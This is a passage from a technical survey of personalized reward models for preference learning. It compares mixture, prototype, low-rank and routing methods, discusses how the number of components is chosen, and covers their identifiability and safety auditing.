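Soft assignment in a mixture model also gives each annotator fractional weights, called responsibilities, but these express the developer's uncertainty about which one of the rewards the annotator has. In the low-rank model, the weights describe how much the annotator cares about each component. Suppose one component gives response A an advantage of 3 over B, another gives it −1, and an annotator has a weight of 0.5 on each. The mixture model predicts that the annotator will choose A with probability 0.61, the average of σ(3) and σ(−1). The low-rank model averages the advantages first, which gives a reward gap of 1 and a probability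 of σ(1) = 0.73.

### Prototypes and bases

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each annotator as a blend of K prototypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the first version, PAL-A, each prototype is a point, and an annotator's ideal point is the weighted average of the prototypes. A neural network maps ideal points and responses into a common space, where responses closer to the ideal point score higher. If the mapping is linear, reward gaps follow the formula above, plus a term that is the same for everyone. In the second version, PAL-B, each prototype is a function of the prompt, and its reward measures how well the response matches the function's output. PAL-B follows the formula directly, and Chen and colleagues recommend it as the default.

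LoRe, which Avinandan Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a frozen reward model to turn each prompt-response pair into an embedding e(x, y). Each component of the mixture, called a basis reward, is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Each annotator's weights on the basis rewards have the same restrictions as in PAL.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that learns the basis rewards with a neural network and allows negative weights. Training is unstable because it must learn both the weights and the basis rewards, which are multiplied together. PReF therefore starts from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the annotator-by-pair table, which gives the best approximation of the table with K components. It then maximizes the likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.

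Allowing negative weights lets a model with the same K represent a wider range of annotators. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, annotators can vary in only K − 1 directions, and the model must place each of them within the region that the prototypes enclose. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL can't fit new users outside that region. With signed weights, five components can represent every combination of five independent tastes. Hard grouping needed 32 groups just to separate high from low on each taste.

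### Annotators as probability distributions

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) keeps track of how uncertain each annotator's weights are. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, compute a personalized prediction as follows:

1. A network turns each of the annotator's comparisons into a normal distribution over positions in a preference space.
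2. VRF multiplies these distributions together, so precise ones count more. If two comparisons give variances of 1 and 0.25, the second counts four times as much, and the combined variance is 0.2.
3. Each basis reward has its own distribution in the same space. The closer it is to the annotator's distribution, the more weight it gets.
4. VRF divides the weighted reward gap by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of the bases' gaps, and applies σ.

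In the example with gaps of 3 and −1 and equal weights, s² is 4 and VRF predicts a probability of 0.65, between the 0.73 of an ordinary blend and the 0.61 of a mixture. VRF therefore treats an even spread of weights partly as uncertainty about the annotator's preferences.

### Routing by prompt or input

The router in MiCRo, the method of Shen and colleagues, sets the weights from the prompt instead of the annotator's identity:

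P(A over B) = Σₖ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)).

In the first stage of training, a prompt about fiction might activate different reward functions from one about physics, but two people with the same prompt get the same prediction. The router receives users' descriptions of what they want only in the second stage. For each training example, it then shifts weight toward the functions that best predicted the choice.

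*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores recordings of robot movement using K components called experts. Each expert scores a recording based on how the robot's states and actions fit together, and a small network weights these scores for each recording. A penalty keeps average use of the experts close to equal. Without it, one expert came to dominate within 1,000 rounds of training.

PrefMoE does not use annotators' identities and gives each recording one score, so it makes the same prediction for two annotators even when they disagree about a pair. It is therefore a single, more flexible reward function, even though its purpose is to handle disagreement.

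### What K counts in these models

In these models, K is the number of prototypes, bases or experts. Adding one gives rewards another direction in which to vary, but does not necessarily divide the annotators into more groups. Some annotators may give the new component a large weight and others almost none, and everyone's comparisons still train every component.

Increasing K also adds more parameters to a shared-reward model than to a mixture model. With 500 annotators and 50 reward coefficients, an extra group in a mixture model adds 51 parameters, while an extra basis adds 550, because it has 50 coefficients and every annotator needs a weight on it. Penalties on the weights reduce the effective number of parameters, but an annotator with 20 comparisons and five weights still has only four comparisons per weight.

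The same K can also mean different things in different methods. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared LoRe with their own method, RBD, on 60 simulated personas who often had opposite preferences. With one basis, RBD predicted 89.0% of held-out choices and LoRe predicted 50.9%. RBD allows signed weights, so one basis can represent both people who like something and people who dislike it. LoRe needs two bases that point in opposite directions to do this, and with two bases it reached 88.8%.

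### Experiments that vary the number

The table shows the results of testing different values of K. Percentages are accuracy on held-out choices. The PrefMoE figures show how robots trained on the learned reward scored.

| Method | Data | Values tried | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL-B | Reddit summaries with two artificial groups | 1, 2 | 60.0%, 92.8% |
| PAL-A | Simulation with three groups | 1, 2, 3 | 72.2%, 84.0%, 91.3% |
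| PAL | Simulated personas, two to six types | 1 to 8 | Rises to 100% as K approaches the number of types |
| PReF | PRISM prompts, simulated annotators | A range | Little gain beyond 6 |
| LoRe | 60 simulated personas | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 50.9% at 1, 88.8% at 2, level by 4 |
| RBD | 60 simulated personas | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 89.0% at 1, level by 4 |
| LoRe | Community Alignment, real annotators | 1, 5, 8, 10, 20 | 63.6% at 1, about 60.8% from 5 up |
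| RBD | Community Alignment, real annotators | 1, 5, 8, 10, 20 | About 67% throughout |
| MiCRo | RPR and HelpSteer2, by attribute | Includes 1 and 5 | On RPR, worse at 1 and 5, then stable |
| PrefMoE | Six simulated robot tasks, human labels | 1, 2, 4 | 77.4, 81.6, 84.3 |

The tests of PAL show that it can recover preference types when they exist. In the Reddit test, most of the ten workers were assigned labels that favored longer summaries and the rest were assigned labels that favored shorter ones, so a single prototype could not fit both. The persona test had 10,000 users of each type, with up to 1,000 comparisons each. Neither test shows how many prototypes PAL needs for real annotators.

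The number of bases at which accuracy levels off doesn't measure the number of annotator types. Eldagla and colleagues used 60 personas with different weights on ten concepts, yet four bases were enough, because some concepts overlap in the reward model's embedding and predicting a choice requires only the sign of the reward gap.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that adding bases beyond six brought little further gain, and the SVD of the training data also had an elbow at six. They suggest using the elbow to choose the number of bases without training a model for each value. This is a starting point, but the evidence comes from one dataset in which GPT-4o simulated the annotators. The test also used 40 answers from each new user. With five answers per user, fewer bases might predict better, but the elbow in the training data would not change.

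Eldagla and colleagues ran the best test with real people, using English-language data from 200 Community Alignment annotators with a median of 225 comparisons each. The original reward model was right 64.0% of the time. RBD improved on it by three percentage points at every K, while LoRe was slightly worse than the original at K = 1 and about three points worse from K = 5 up. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices, so it had largely memorized them. RBD penalizes large rewards, using penalties tuned at K = 8 for every K. Extra bases do much less harm when a penalty limits memorization.

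LoRe's published accuracies were higher, but Eldagla and colleagues trace the difference to a formatting error in the released code. Only rejected responses appeared with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen response by punctuation. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%. Any choice of K based on the faulty data would be unreliable.

MiCRo's results show why extra components can fail to help even when they do no harm. Of the ten reward functions that Shen and colleagues trained on the nine-attribute dataset RPR, six were right on fewer than 40% of the clarity comparisons but more than 70% of the creativity ones. Three others were right on over 90% for clarity and under 35% for creativity, and the last fell between these two patterns. The ten components had therefore learned far fewer than ten distinct preferences, at least on these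 two attributes. VRF uses a penalty to keep its bases distinct, and removing that penalty lowered accuracy on simulated users from 95.3% to 91.7%.

PrefMoE's scores were still rising at K = 4, the largest value tried, so the test doesn't show where they level off. The larger models also have more parameters, which could explain part of the gain. Yuan and colleagues found that PrefMoE had almost no advantage over a single expert when there were 10 annotators but a large one when there were 100, which they attribute to more diverse preferences. Another possible explanation is that PrefMoE is more robust to noise, since each additional 10% of labels they flipped at random lowered its score by 3.4 points and the single expert's by 6.8.

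Researchers sometimes fix the number of shared rewards, K, without testing it. Chen and colleagues set K = 1 for Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, because its annotators followed a strict rubric. This seems reasonable, since users disagreed on only 701 of the 12,487 training pairs labelled by more than one user. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight shared rewards for their Attributes dataset, where simulated users differ on seven traits such as length and formality. Seven should be enough if users add up their preferences for each trait and the rewards can have positive or negative weights.

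### Checking whether personal weights help

Before choosing K, a developer should check whether personal weights improve predictions at all. RBD makes this easy by splitting each annotator's weights into a population average and a personal deviation:

wᵢ = w̄ + δᵢ.

Setting every δᵢ to zero leaves one shared reward. On Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so RBD's whole improvement came from a better shared reward. Personal weights did not help even among the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons. (The shared reward still comes from pooled choices, so it can misjudge the average preference in the way that the sign estimator tries to avoid.)

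A second check is to predict each annotator's choices using another annotator's weights. On the simulated personas, an annotator's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than those of a randomly chosen other annotator, but on PRISM and Community Alignment the difference was about zero.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether RBD could detect personal preferences in PRISM by adding an artificial preference to its embeddings, with two groups that wanted opposite things. Personal rewards then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a shared reward. They caution that real preferences could be weaker or take a form that RBD can't represent. The result also fits the finding in *PEBS* that almost no PRISM raters had reversed preferences overall.

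Lee and colleagues report a gain on PRISM, where VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model. VRF also differs from the pooled model in its training loss and number of reward outputs, so the gain may not come from personal weights. Testing VRF on each person's choices using someone else's weights would help settle this.

### Weights from few comparisons

A new annotator's weights have to come from that person's own choices. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on PAL's error for new users. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

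√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where D is the size of the embedding, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons from the new user. The first term is the error in the shared parts of the model and the second the error in the personal weights. Raising K from 2 to 8 requires four times as many comparisons from the new user to keep the second term the same. The proof covers PAL-A with a linear mapping.

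Personal weights fitted to too few comparisons can be less accurate than a single model for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues froze RBD's bases and fitted weights to 60 new annotators. With five comparisons per annotator, these weights were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the population's weights, and they were never more accurate, even with 50 comparisons. Lee and colleagues tested PReF on simulated users with very diverse preferences. It predicted 94.4% of choices by users in the training data but 81.1% of choices by new users, while a pooled model predicted 90.5% of the new users' choices. When labels were scarce, group models also worked better than individual models for PREC's simulated robot users.

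To learn a new user's preferences with fewer questions, PReF asks them to compare the pair of responses whose predicted difference in reward is most uncertain given their earlier answers. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, fitting each person's weights from 15 answers. The volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default one in 67% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But PReF chose each personalized response from a large set of rewrites, while the default response was not selected this way, so some of the gain could come from choosing rewrites that most people would like. A fairer baseline would have used a pooled reward model to choose from the same rewrites.

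### Bases without fixed meanings

Even unlimited data can't determine a unique set of basis rewards when the weights can be negative, although it can determine the groups of an identifiable mixture. Suppose the bases are brevity and warmth, and an annotator weights them 0.8 and 0.2. Replacing the bases with "brevity plus warmth" and "brevity minus warmth", and the weights with 0.5 and 0.3, leaves every predicted choice the same. In general, any invertible K × K matrix can transform the bases without changing the predictions if its inverse transforms the weights.

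Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one rules out some sets of prototypes, but more than one set may still fit. If all annotators' rewards lie well inside the region that the prototypes enclose, the prototypes can move outward and still produce the same rewards with different weights.

A developer should therefore interpret only quantities that don't depend on the choice of bases. Eldagla and colleagues examine the population's reward and each annotator's complete reward. Shenfeld and colleagues extract the main directions in which their bases vary and prompt GPT-4 to name each direction from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. One of the names, "Informal vs. Formal", matches a trait built into the data.

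Such names are less certain when nobody knows the true traits. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting examples of six concepts, then computed a direction in the embedding for each concept from each model's examples. The two directions for creativity had a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical, but those for repetition had a similarity of −0.25, so they pointed partly opposite ways. A basis may therefore seem to reward repetition or penalize it, depending on which model wrote the examples.

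### Auditing a continuum

A team with four groups can test four reward models. If each annotator instead has personal weights on the shared rewards, there may be as many reward functions as annotators, and each new annotator adds another.

Testing the components covers some of the risk. If all weights are non-negative and every component scores a safe response above an unsafe one, every blend does too. Negative weights remove this guarantee, because a negative weight reverses a component's ranking.

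Even with non-negative weights, a blend can rank highest a response that no component ranks highest. Suppose one component scores responses X, Y and Z at 10, 0 and 6, and another scores them at 0, 10 and 6. The first ranks X highest and the second ranks Y highest, but an equal blend ranks Z highest, with a score of 6 against 5 for X and Y. An audit of only each component's top-scoring responses would miss Z.

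Shen and colleagues suggest running each of MiCRo's reward functions on safety datasets and disabling any that give unusually high scores to rejected responses. They also suggest having people inspect the responses each function scores highest. Both checks should also cover blends of the functions, especially those with extreme weights and those that many users share.

A developer who can validate only a few models could still use a low-rank reward to form groups. They would then choose the number of bases separately from the number of deployed models, using held-out prediction for the bases and how many models they can validate for the deployed models. The developer should group annotators by their predicted reward gaps on a fixed set of response pairs, not by their raw weights. Doubling a basis and halving every annotator's weight on it leaves all predictions the same, but it changes the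 distances between annotators' weights and could change the groups.
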